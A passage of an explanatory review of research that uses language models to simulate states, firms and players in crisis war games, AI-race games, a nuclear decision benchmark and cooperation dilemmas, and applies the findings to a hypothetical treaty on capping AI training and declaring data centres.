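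Each menu had three to six options, so random picks would match between 17% and 33% of the students' choices. In the second round, the models did about as well as chance. This may be because a single prompt covered both rounds, so the models apparently chose their second moves without learning how the first had turned out, which the students had discussed. The wildfire exercise, where agreement was highest, also had only one round. It is hard to say whether even 54% is low without knowing how often two groups of students would agree with each other.

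The models mostly gave cooperative reasons for their choices. About a third of their explanations relied mainly on stability and de-escalation. But that category also included deterrence and signals to adversaries, so a model's explanation could be counted there even when the model was making a threat. The study is stronger evidence against a universal tendency to escalate than it is for the models being peaceful.

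### Turning the escalation down

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested whether users without technical skills could reduce escalation. They reran Rivera's neutral situation with Mistral-7B, a small model, and played ten games with each change they tested.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
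| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38 |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48 |
| Instruction to balance aims against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28 |
| Instruction to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57 |

Another version added a summary of about 50 words on escalation research and lowered the score by only 8%. The instruction to think about de-escalation lowered the score more and also eliminated nuclear attacks, which were already rare.

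Elbaum and Panter focus mainly on models that advise officials, where less escalation may well be better advice. A simulated adversary, though, has to be accurate, and the experiment doesn't show whether a score of 6.37 or 2.76 is closer to what a real government would do. If the drafters of the A–B agreement told their simulated B to consider de-escalation, they would probably get a calmer B and might conclude that their treaty was safer than it is.

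### Model, training text or game

League and Dawson distinguish three explanations for the escalation. Payne attributes it to the models, Panda and Reddie attribute it to the training text, and League and Dawson suspect the design of the games.

Models behave differently under the same rules. In one scenario from *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a test of loyalty among allies, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went further than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities in a 16-turn game. Rivera's results for GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base also suggest that post-training matters, although an untuned model may pick from a menu partly at random. Payne adds that the models showed little horror at all-out nuclear war, even after reminders of what it would do. But a fixed disposition can't explain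 why GPT-5.2 was restrained in some games and aggressive in others.

Rivera and colleagues proposed the training-text explanation in 2024, before Panda and Reddie's essay. They suggested that models escalate because scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts grow than about how they subside, and said that the idea needed testing. One problem with the explanation is that it fits almost any result. The National Security Institute also cites training text, but to explain why its simulated Russia was too measured. Another problem is that the pattern of escalation predates language models. Lamparth and colleagues cite research on early US military wargames, where play became more "rational" but also more nuclear when human players were replaced by computer models that had not been trained on strategists such as Schelling and Kahn.

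The evidence that game design affects behavior is more direct, because several researchers changed the game while keeping the model the same. Lamparth's team ran its game with and without three priorities from the president: protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. With the priorities, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were less likely to choose to hold fire unless fired upon, even though one priority was to avoid escalation. The team simulated 80 games per version, so its results are better evidence that goals matter than League and Dawson's few runs.

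Payne's rules also favour escalation. A side that made a concession while its opponent pressed on would lose territory. One scenario warned that weakness would cause allies to defect, and another that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. Never conceding may simply have been good play. (*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) goes further, with a game in which a nuclear launch is always the best move.)

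On this evidence, the design of a game strongly affects whether simulated leaders escalate, and the choice of model affects how far they go. Training text may explain the differences between models, but nobody has isolated its effect. It is also unclear how unusual the models' behaviour is, because Payne tested no human players, and people might have escalated too under the same rules. Real leaders, who have avoided nuclear war since 1945, are not directly comparable because they were not competing for points on a territory scale.

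### An experiment to separate the causes

League and Dawson propose testing one fixed version of one model on four variants of a single game. The variants differ in whether players write their own moves or choose from a menu, and in whether they set their own goals or receive them. The results below are invented to show what such an experiment could reveal.

| Games with a nuclear attack (%) | Players set their own goals | Players receive a goal |
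|---|---|---|
| Players write their own moves | 5 | 45 |
| Players choose from a menu | 25 | 95 |

In this example, giving players a goal adds 40 points when they write their own moves and 70 when they choose from a menu, an average of 55. The menu adds 20 points when players are not given a goal and 50 when they are, an average of 35. Each feature's effect is 30 points larger when the other is present. A researcher who changed both at once would see a rise from 5% to 95% and could not tell which feature was responsible.

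League and Dawson estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough. With 100 games of each version, the standard error of each average effect is at most 5 points, which is small enough to detect a difference of about 15 points. The standard error of the 30-point interaction could be as high as 10 points, so detecting a smaller interaction would require more games.

A menu that lists a nuclear strike is a reminder that the option exists, so the players who write their own moves should receive the same list of weapons. Someone who doesn't know which version produced a game should decide whether it contained a nuclear attack. The researchers should also test more than one goal. "Settle the dispute on your terms" encourages force in a way that "keep the trade route open" may not, and League and Dawson's runs can't show whether other goals would also have caused escalation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making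 Benchmark* (2026) uses a similar method, adding framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios.

This experiment would measure the effect of the game but could not separate the effects of a model's training text from those of its post-training. To separate them, researchers could run the four versions of the game with an open-weight model before and after post-training. They could then train another copy on histories of crises that ended in negotiation and see whether it escalates less. To learn whether the models behave like people, they would need human teams to play the same four versions. If people also escalated when given a goal, the model might be imitating human players fairly well even though the game would be a poor imitation of a crisis.

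### Why a plausible adversary may still be a poor guide

The National Security Institute used specialists' judgement as a substitute for real Russian adversaries. Their judgement can expose obvious mistakes, such as a simulated leader who ignores an attack, but it is much weaker evidence that the model would predict what Russia does.

Several moves can be plausible at once. If State B receives an inspection request, it could admit the inspectors, ask for more time, demand a visit to one of A's centres first, refuse on security grounds or leave the agreement. A specialist might find all five believable. A model that picked one at random would then always seem plausible to that specialist but would predict B's real reply only one time in five.

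Specialists also learn about a government partly from the same published writing that a model trains on. When they judge a simulated leader realistic, that may show only that the model reproduces the standard account they learned. That account can be wrong in the crises that matter most. In September 1962, US intelligence analysts judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to station nuclear missiles in Cuba, and photographs showed the missiles there the following month. If a simulated Khrushchev had sent the missiles, those analysts might well have called the simulation unrealistic.

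The attachés knew that a model was playing Russia, which further weakens the Arctic ratings. No human expert played the same role for a blind comparison, and specialists might have found a retired NATO officer's portrayal of Russia too rational as well. The specialists also disagreed widely about some aspects of the model's play.

Predicting decisions before they are made would be a better test. A team that simulates B could ask the model how likely the real government is to make particular decisions within a few months, such as accepting a proposed clause in the next round of talks. It would record the answers and later compare their accuracy with that of specialists' forecasts and of a simple rule based on how often the government has agreed to such things. Routine decisions come up often enough to build a record, but a model that predicts them well could still fail in a crisis, when leaders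 face choices they have never made.

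## Simulated governments and companies in AI races and treaties

People drafting an AI treaty need to know whether a government or company would keep a promise to slow down. Crisis games provide little evidence about that, but a few simulations deal with AI races directly, and a benchmark on nuclear policy includes questions about joining treaties.

### Four models play their own developers

In an open-source simulation from May 2026, four models run the companies that made them. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind, and DeepSeek's model plays DeepSeek. Each turn lasts a year, and each company takes up to two actions without seeing the others' choices. The seven possible actions are buying computing power, speeding up data-centre construction in the company's country, investing money, building influence, publishing a narrative, weakening a competitor and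 lobbying the company's government. The companies can also send each other short messages.

The United States and China have resources and values in this world, but nobody plays them, so no government can propose or refuse a treaty. Panels of three models (Claude, GPT and Gemini) judge whether each move obeys the rules, score the companies' conduct and the state of the world, and adjust the two countries' values every year. Of the four companies, only DeepSeek has no judge from its own model family.

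The designers can also schedule shocks. In one scenario, when the US took over part of the country's computing power and China put its AI companies under state oversight, the simulated companies hoarded resources. In another, a breakthrough in understanding how models work made the companies more open. The world scored higher in runs where the companies messaged each other.

These are impressions from a few dozen runs of three turns each, without statistical analysis. A company's score combined its resources with the judges' rating of its conduct. When conduct counted for more, the companies were more restrained in buying computing power, so their cooperation partly reflects what the designers chose to reward. The companies were also always truthful about their actions, which removes the problem that inspections are meant to solve.

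### Is a model a good stand-in for its developer?

A developer decides how its model should behave, and the model's training data probably includes much of what the developer has published. But post-training mainly teaches a model how to treat its users, not what the company's board would do if a rival were about to overtake it, or how much money the company has left. In the simulation, DeepSeek's model kept moving towards transparency and democracy, against the values it had been assigned. The designers don't know why, but suggest that their rules may encourage it.

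Models from one developer can also behave very differently. In the two-company race in *Humans Are More Diverse*, a safe choice moves a company forward one step, while an unsafe one moves it one and a half steps and earns more that round. The company ahead at the end wins a large prize, but may lose everything if it made many unsafe choices. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano made the unsafe choice 17% of the time and its GPT-5.4-nano 54%, so they can't both be a good guide to how OpenAI would behave. The two Claude models made the unsafe choice 22% and 33% of the time, three Gemini models 73% to 83%, and human players 56%.

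The human players also varied much more. A clustering program found eleven common patterns of play, and people used all of them. All of Claude Opus 5's games and 93% of Claude Sonnet 5's fell into just two. So if one model played all 40 firms in a simulated population, the firms would probably be too alike, even if their average behaviour were right. (The people were taking part in an experiment and had no real company to lose.)

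Swapping the models' roles in the four-company simulation, so that Claude runs DeepSeek and DeepSeek's model runs Anthropic, could test how well the models represent the companies. If each model behaved much the same way in its new role, the results would reflect the models' own tendencies and reveal very little about the companies.

### What human players bring

People have played similar games for years. In Intelligence Rising, teams play the US, China and two technology companies as they develop increasingly powerful AI. Each team invests in research and takes two policy actions per turn, which it makes up and may keep secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often with dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators learned from 43 games.

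Only a few of those games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. The facilitator then secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and made cheating easier or harder depending on how much effort had gone into verification. Usually at least one party cheated. Teams about to deploy the most advanced AI never held back because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered them that choice in almost every game.

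The players did many things that the rules did not require. Those playing China and its technology company usually planned their turns together, though they had been told they were separate teams. American companies often acted without their government's knowledge. Players running the US sometimes spent their actions on winning the next election. A model might do any of these things, but only if the designer includes elections in the game and allows the model to communicate privately, lie and take actions that are not on a preset list.

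Human players are a weak standard for judging a simulated China, though. None of the in-person games took place there, and the mostly Western players were less comfortable in Chinese roles. Even Americans struggled to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president. The three facilitators had helped design the game, and they filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. Some of their findings follow from the rules. For example, they report that governments reacted too slowly, but they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early.

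Another pair of tabletop games suggests that it matters who proposes a treaty. According to a participant in both, the US government in the first game was more competent and more worried about AI than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China's government was the competent and worried one, but its attempt at a pause failed and the AIs won easily.

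According to the participant, the US could offer China something better than the likely alternative, a US win in the race. China had nothing comparable to offer because the US had more computing power and influence, and China couldn't even get Brazil to back its proposal. But these results come from one game of each kind. The second game began only about nine months before superintelligence, and another participant thought China could have played more boldly.

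If the explanation is right, an A–B agreement with the same text could succeed or fail depending on which state is ahead. A simulation of B needs to include what B would get without an agreement.

### Treaty questions in a nuclear benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, from CSIS and Scale AI, comes closer to treaty decisions than most crisis games do. It tests eight models on 151 scenarios in which real countries are the decision-makers, and repeats each question five times. In the 25 arms control scenarios, the model advises a state on whether to cooperate with an agreement. In one, a nuclear power is deciding whether to join a ban on weapons tests, and its own weapons officials warn that joining would slow their work.

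A model's restraint in a crisis did not predict its willingness to cooperate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the models least likely to threaten or use nuclear weapons, but it advised against cooperation 54% of the time, more often than five of the other seven models. Drafters who chose a model to play B because it showed restraint in war games could be surprised by how it handles a treaty.

The table shows how often each model advised the US and China against cooperating.

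| Model | Developer's country | Advising the US (%) | Advising China (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | US | 64.4 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | US | 85.6 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | US | 49.4 | 50.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 53.0 | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 55.8 | 67.4 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | China | 43.3 | 49.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | China | 77.4 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | China | 51.0 | 60.7 |

All four Chinese models recommended against cooperation more often when advising China than when advising the US. Three of the four American models recommended against it more often when advising the US. Models may make their home country the harder negotiating partner, but in such a large set of results this pattern could easily be a coincidence. The models' advice on nuclear threats and attacks shows no such split. The researchers did not group models by country themselves, because the models also differ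 in size, age and safety training.

The differences between models from the same country are much larger. ERNIE advised China against cooperating 49% of the time and GLM 92%, so using a Chinese model to simulate China's government still leaves most of the uncertainty. The same is true of using one to simulate the US government, where the Chinese models ranged from 43% to 77%.

The fixed options may have kept models from giving the most useful answers. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. A simulated B should therefore be free to make a counter-offer. The order of the options also affected the answers. Llama picked whichever arms control option came second 65% of the time, so anyone who uses fixed options should shuffle them.

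The benchmark's 25 non-proliferation scenarios are relevant to enforcement because the model must recommend how strongly to act against another state's nuclear programme. Most answers recommended a middle course, such as covert sabotage. Claude recommended no intervention 48% of the time, compared with 32% for DeepSeek, and the strongest option less than 1% of the time, compared with 9% for DeepSeek. If a model also plays A, the choice of model will affect how severely A punishes B.

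In another set of scenarios, states considered building their own nuclear weapons. Every model advised against it about 99% of the time or more. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so this advice would poorly predict what governments do. The prompt asked for a recommendation, and drafters should instead ask their simulated B what its government would do.

The researchers also tested the effect of framing, but only in the escalation scenarios, where they added one sentence about a threat to the state's survival and another that mentioned a strategic nuclear strike. Together these raised the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. Changing the country had a larger effect, with the average share rising from 10% for the US to 31% for North Korea. The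 arms control questions had no version without an added sentence, so the researchers could not measure how much framing affects advice on treaties. They also had no human answers to compare with the models'.

### Changing the language of the prompt

All of the benchmark's prompts were in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* tested nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Each model advised a fictional nuclear power on the last move of a contest with an opponent that couldn't retaliate. When the nuclear power was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and no Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it did so in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. Five other models showed no such effect, mostly because they nearly always recommended a launch in every language.

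The language the model reasoned in affected its decisions more than the language of the question did. In the first situation, Claude Sonnet launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English about an English prompt, and 37% of the time when told to reason in Japanese about the same prompt. With neither instruction, it launched 40% of the time, so even a sentence that seems purely procedural can change what a simulated leader does.

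The study did not include Chinese. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers Chinese, but it examines descriptions of governments rather than strategic choices. In a large open training dataset, text that the Chinese state had scripted or selected overlapped with 1.6% of all the Chinese documents, but with up to 24% of those that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions. After further training on 6,400 scripted news articles, a small open model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese text had a weaker effect.

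They also asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they picked the Chinese answer about half the time. Answers from GPT-4o and two Claude models showed the same tilt when a model judged them.

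An American model that simulates the Chinese government in English will probably rely heavily on what outsiders have written about China. In Chinese, its answers may be closer to how that government presents itself. Neither is what officials say to each other in private, so switching to Chinese would not necessarily make the simulation more accurate. Drafters could run B in both languages, with the same instruction about which language to reason in, and ask a specialist about any move that appears in only one language.

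There is less evidence about a Chinese model playing Washington. Waight's team tested commercial models from American companies only, and found that language had no clear effect on their answers about the US. DeepSeek and Qwen, the two Chinese models in the nuclear strike study, launched in at least 83% of runs in every language and situation, which makes them poor subjects for measuring how language affects restraint.

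### One round of the A–B agreement

Suppose that the A–B agreement has been in force for a year, and B must decide whether to exceed the cap at an undeclared data centre. The drafters could give their simulated B this prompt:

> You lead State B. Your intelligence service estimates a 10% chance that State A is secretly exceeding the cap. If you exceed it at an undeclared site, A has a 50% chance of finding out. A would then end the agreement and block your chip imports. You may comply, cheat, give notice to leave, or propose something else. What does your government do?

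The agreement itself contains almost none of this. The drafters had to make several assumptions:

- **What B believes about A.** *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China is not obviously racing to build superintelligence, but may feel forced to if the idea of a race takes hold. B's belief may therefore depend on speeches in A as much as on inspections.
- **How likely A is to catch B**, through inspections or its own intelligence.
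- **What A would do about it.**
- **What B gains** by complying, by cheating, or by leaving and racing openly.
- **Who decides.** The prompt treats B as one person, but B's security ministry and its AI companies may want different things.

The next table puts invented numbers on the outcomes for B. Higher is better.

| B's choice | A keeps the agreement | A is secretly cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 60 | 0 |
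| Cheat | 80 if A misses it, 20 if A finds out | 30 |
| Leave | 30 | 30 |

Let *r* be the probability B assigns to A cheating, and *d* the probability that A would catch B cheating. On average, complying is worth 60(1 − *r*) to B and cheating is worth (80 − 60*d*)(1 − *r*) + 30*r*. Leaving is always worth 30.

| Chance that A is cheating (*r*) | Chance that A catches B (*d*) | Comply | Cheat | Leave | Best move |
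|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 54 | 48 | 30 | Comply |
| 40% | 50% | 36 | 42 | 30 | Cheat |
| 40% | 75% | 36 | 33 | 30 | Comply |

The first two rows differ only in B's belief about A, and that difference is enough to switch B from complying to cheating. With a 50% chance of being caught, B's best move changes when *r* passes 25%. A drafter who set *r* to 10% in the prompt and ran it 200 times might conclude that the treaty was safe, when the result depended on a number the drafter had made up.

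The third row shows a possible repair, a right to visit suspected sites. If it raised the chance of detection to 75%, B would do better to comply, even with its more pessimistic view of A. B's inspectors could also visit suspected sites in A, which might make B less suspicious.

Drafters should do this arithmetic themselves. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, the small model checked for understanding got only 17% of its expected-payoff calculations right. A language model is more useful for suggesting moves that the table leaves out. For example, it might suggest that B offer to stay in the agreement if A first opens one of its own undeclared sites. The drafters would then have to decide whether A could accept.

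## Simulated negotiation and shared-resource games as policy tests

The payoff table for State B covers one choice by one government, but most rules have to work on many parties who meet repeatedly and react to what the others did last time. Economists have long studied such situations by having volunteers play simple games for money, and researchers now have language models play the same games. Each model agent receives the rules, the payoffs and a record of past rounds, then chooses an action. The software calculates the payoffs and starts the next round. To test a policy, the researcher makes one change to the rules, such as adding a fine, runs the game again and compares the outcomes.

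Using a model to compare rules requires that its bias stay constant when a rule changes. Researchers can check this for many of these games because people have played them under the same rule changes.

### Three dilemmas in numbers

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Two states are in much the same position if each would like to be the only one to break a cap on AI training.

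Repetition can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose each player defects permanently once the other defects, and the match has a chance *p* of ending after each round, so it lasts 1/*p* rounds on average. Cooperating throughout yields an average total of 3/*p*. Defecting from the start yields 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 4 + 1/*p*. Cooperation therefore yields more as long as *p* is below one half.

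In a public goods game, players choose how many of their tokens to contribute to a shared pool, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among them. With seven players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, each player ends with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything. But each contributed token returns only about 0.23 tokens to its contributor, so a player who gives nothing while the other six give everything ends with about 47 tokens, and the others end with about 27.

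In a commons dilemma, the players share a resource that regrows. For example, five fishers might share a lake that starts with 100 tons of fish, where whatever is left at the end of each month doubles, up to 100 tons. They can each take 10 tons every month forever. If each tries to take 12, the lake falls to 80 tons after the first month's regrowth, then to 40 after the second, and the third month's catch empties it.

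### The shared lake and its successor

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that tests whether language models can manage a shared resource. In one version, five copies of a model fished a lake for up to 12 months and could talk after each month's catch became public. Two other versions used a pasture and a polluted river with the same arithmetic. GPT-4o did best of the 15 models and kept the resource from collapsing for the full year in 8 of 15 runs. Most models never lasted the full year, and several fished the lake out in the first month.

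The researchers then let the agents talk, which reduced overuse by 21%, and 62% of what the agents said was negotiation. The number of surviving runs fell from 8 to 5 when they added a greedy newcomer to a group of GPT-4o agents, a difference that could easily be chance. The agents also did much better after a prompt that asked them to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the wording of the prompt, which tells the agents that the resource will shrink "if everyone takes more than" a certain amount, and the software fills in the sustainable limit. The prompt therefore makes a moral appeal and also gives the agents the calculated limit. If the agents improved because they were given the limit, the prompt would do little for real fishers who already know it.

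*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, July 2026) is a successor that uses newer models. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 shared an energy reserve, with instructions to keep their own electricity running. The main comparison varied only how fast the reserve refilled. All three models preserved the reserve when demand stayed within its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, all three drew the reserve down, and by rounds 5 to 7 it had fallen below the level at which it refilled fastest.

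Selfishness alone doesn't explain this. The researchers calculated that purely self-interested users who valued each round at 95% of the one before would keep the reserve going. The agents behaved more like users who cared much less about the future. But the agents couldn't talk or see one another's withdrawals, so the experiment can't show whether newer models manage a commons better than GPT-4o did.

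### A shorter future

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which models made almost 32,000 decisions. Six of the tournaments began with 24 players, two copies each of ten classic strategies and two models. One classic strategy, tit for tat, cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. In each of five phases, every player played every other, and the better strategies gained copies at the expense of the worse ones.

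The main rule change was to the chance that a match would end after each round. By the calculation above, cooperation can be worthwhile when that chance is 10% or 25%, but not when it is 75%. This table shows how often two of the models cooperated.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) | GPT-4o-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2 | 87.6 |
| 25% | 76.8 | 87.1 |
| 75% | 2.2 | 95.7 |

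With identical prompts, an analyst who used Gemini would conclude that cooperation collapses when the parties don't expect to meet again, while one who used GPT-4o-mini would conclude that it holds steady or even rises. Each of these tournaments ran only once, and GPT-4o-mini's copies died out after two phases of the last one, so its 95.7% comes from about 120 decisions. Even so, chance can't explain a gap of more than 90 points.

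### Fines, rewards and contracts

Drafters often want to know whether a penalty will make people comply. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted a public goods experiment in which people could choose a group that allowed punishments and rewards. Seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds with the numbers in the example above. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to take three from another agent or to give another agent one.

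Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, almost the same as the 18.3 that people had contributed. But people handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward, compared with 0.06 for Llama. The rule therefore worked quite differently for Llama than for people, which a comparison of contributions alone would miss. No model punished more often than it rewarded. Several models trained to reason at length before answering contributed far less, with o1-mini giving only 5.4 tokens on average.

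*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compared Qwen 2.5 models with people in a ten-round public goods game, with and without punishment. Punishment raised people's contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens out of 20 but slightly lowered the models' contributions. The models' bias therefore differed between the two rules, and the simulation got the direction of punishment's effect wrong. The models were small and old, so this is more a warning about the method than a finding about current models.

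Newer models respond to some rule changes. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four dilemmas, and all six defected when the game was played once with no special rules. It then tested repeated play, public reputations, a mediator that could act for the players, and contracts. Contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation. Repeated play worked much less well when agents kept changing partners.

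A contract can make cooperation the best choice in a prisoner's dilemma. In *CoopEval*'s version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose the players sign a contract that requires a lone defector to transfer 2 to the other player. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0, so cooperation is best whatever the other player does. For the A–B agreement, this suggests considering a deposit that a state loses if it cheats. The game enforces its contracts automatically, but two states would first have to agree on who holds the deposit and who decides whether a state has cheated.

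### A game between developers, regulators and users

Buscemi and colleagues applied the method to AI regulation. In their game, a developer decides whether to comply with safety rules, a regulator decides whether to enforce them, and a user decides whether to adopt the product. The developer gains 4 if the user adopts, loses 0.5 by complying, and loses 1.5 if the regulator catches a violation. The regulator also gains 4 from adoption and loses either 0.5 or 5 by enforcing.

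In one version, users can see the regulator's reputation and adopt only if it enforces the rules. This gives the regulator a reason to enforce them, because a lenient regulator loses the payoff of 4 it would earn from adoption. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), which supplied the game's mathematical model, found that such users lead to effective regulation if enforcement isn't too expensive.

The two models tested produced opposite results in single-round games. With GPT-4o, discerning users led to more adoption and compliance. With Mistral Large, users refused to adopt, developers ignored the rules and regulators didn't enforce them. Neither pattern changed much when the cost of enforcement rose from 0.5 to 5, although the mathematical model predicts that it should. That model's predictions match GPT-4o's results when the cost is low and Mistral Large's when it is high. Both language models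 are old, but a team that tested only one of them would have seen no sign of a problem.

### Agents that contribute whatever the risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) is the most thorough check on whether current models respond to incentives. It reports 3,950 games with five models. In each game, six players started with 40 units each and contributed 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of 120, everyone risked losing whatever they had kept. On average, the group does best by contributing nothing when the chance of that loss is below 50%, and by contributing exactly 120 units when it is above 50%, for example 20 from each player.

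People playing by the same rules reached the target in half of their games at a 90% risk and in none at 10%. Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every risk above zero. Four of the five, including Grok 4.20, also contributed when there was no risk and contributing only wasted money.

Part of the explanation is that the prompt did not specify the player's goal. Adding the sentence "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff" to a neutrally worded version changed some of the results. The table shows average contributions per player, in units.

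| | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best average for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution at low risk to the fair share at high risk. A very cautious player might reasonably contribute 20 units to avoid even a 10% chance of losing everything, which could justify how Claude and Gemini played at low risk. But when Huynh and colleagues asked in separate conversations which strategy earned more on average, all three models mostly answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk, while Claude and Gemini hardly changed their play. Asking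 a model to explain the incentives is therefore a poor way to check whether it will act on them.

Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target. When a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the groups reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually stopped contributing in the last round and the others had not contributed enough extra to cover the shortfall. A rule that works in a simulation with copies of one model may therefore fail if one party behaves differently.

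### Averages, stories and textbook games

Language models can match people's average behaviour even when individual behaviour differs greatly. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) used language models to repeat a human experiment in which hundreds of players in a network played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. The researchers tried nine open models and continued with a Llama 4 model, which came closest to the human data. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as people's had. But on a regular grid, individual cooperation rates varied less among the agents (standard deviation 0.07) than among people (0.17), and the agents also reacted differently to what their neighbours had done. Making a fifth of the agents play at random improved the match in some respects but didn't remove the difference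 in reactions. Because the researchers chose the model for its fit, even the agreement on averages somewhat overstates how well language models reproduce human behaviour.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists fifteen studies that compared models with people in strategic games, and each reports at least one difference. That is unsurprising, because a large experiment will nearly always find some difference. A more serious limit is that the human players were volunteers, not companies or governments.

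The wording of a game can also change the result when the rules stay the same. *Humans Are More Diverse* described the AI race to a small Qwen model through eight different stories, and the share of unsafe choices ranged from 0% to about 33%. When the letters P and Q replaced "safe" and "unsafe", six of the stories changed the model's behaviour if P meant safe, but none did if Q meant safe. The model failed a test of whether it understood the game, so a stronger model might be less sensitive to wording.

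A model may also recognise a famous game and repeat the textbook analysis. Payne and Alloui-Cros think this can't explain the results of their tournaments, because the matches had uncertain lengths and included other models as opponents. Teo, however, found that the Qwen 2.5 models cooperated more when told that a game had no fixed end, as textbook theory would suggest, but didn't defect in a round that the prompt identified as the last. Teo concludes that they had learned an association with a type of game and weren't reasoning through this one. In Chupilkin's war game, by contrast, announcing the final round led to war every time. The result of simulating an expiry date for the A–B agreement will therefore probably depend heavily on the model.

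### Whether to declare a data centre

Suppose that B makes its companies responsible for declaring their data centres. Declaring costs a firm $4 million a year, mostly in time spent on inspections and lost secrecy. A firm that hides its centre pays nothing unless B's regulator audits it, which happens with probability *a* each year. An audit finds a hidden centre 80% of the time, and the fine is $20 million. (All these figures are invented.)

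If a firm is audited with probability *a*, hiding costs it 0.8 × *a* × $20 million on average, or $16 million × *a*. Declaring costs $4 million, so it is cheaper when *a* is above 25%. In general, if declaring costs *c*, the fine is *F* and an audit succeeds with probability *d*, declaring is cheaper when *a* > *c*/(*dF*). The same reasoning applied to Buscemi and colleagues' game, with users who always adopt, gives a threshold of 0.5/1.5, or one third.

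This calculation doesn't require a language model, but a simulation could help by suggesting an option that the drafters left out. In the invented population described at the start, nine firms split their equipment among buildings that were each just below the size that must be declared. Suppose this costs $1 million a year and is legal under the draft.

| Audit probability | Declare ($ million) | Hide ($ million) | Split ($ million) |
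|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 25% | 4 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 40% | 4 | 6.4 | 1 |

Splitting is cheapest in every row, and neither more audits nor a larger fine would change that. The drafters need to change the definition instead, for example by counting all of a firm's connected buildings as one centre. They can confirm the loophole just by reading the text, as with B's four-stage training run.

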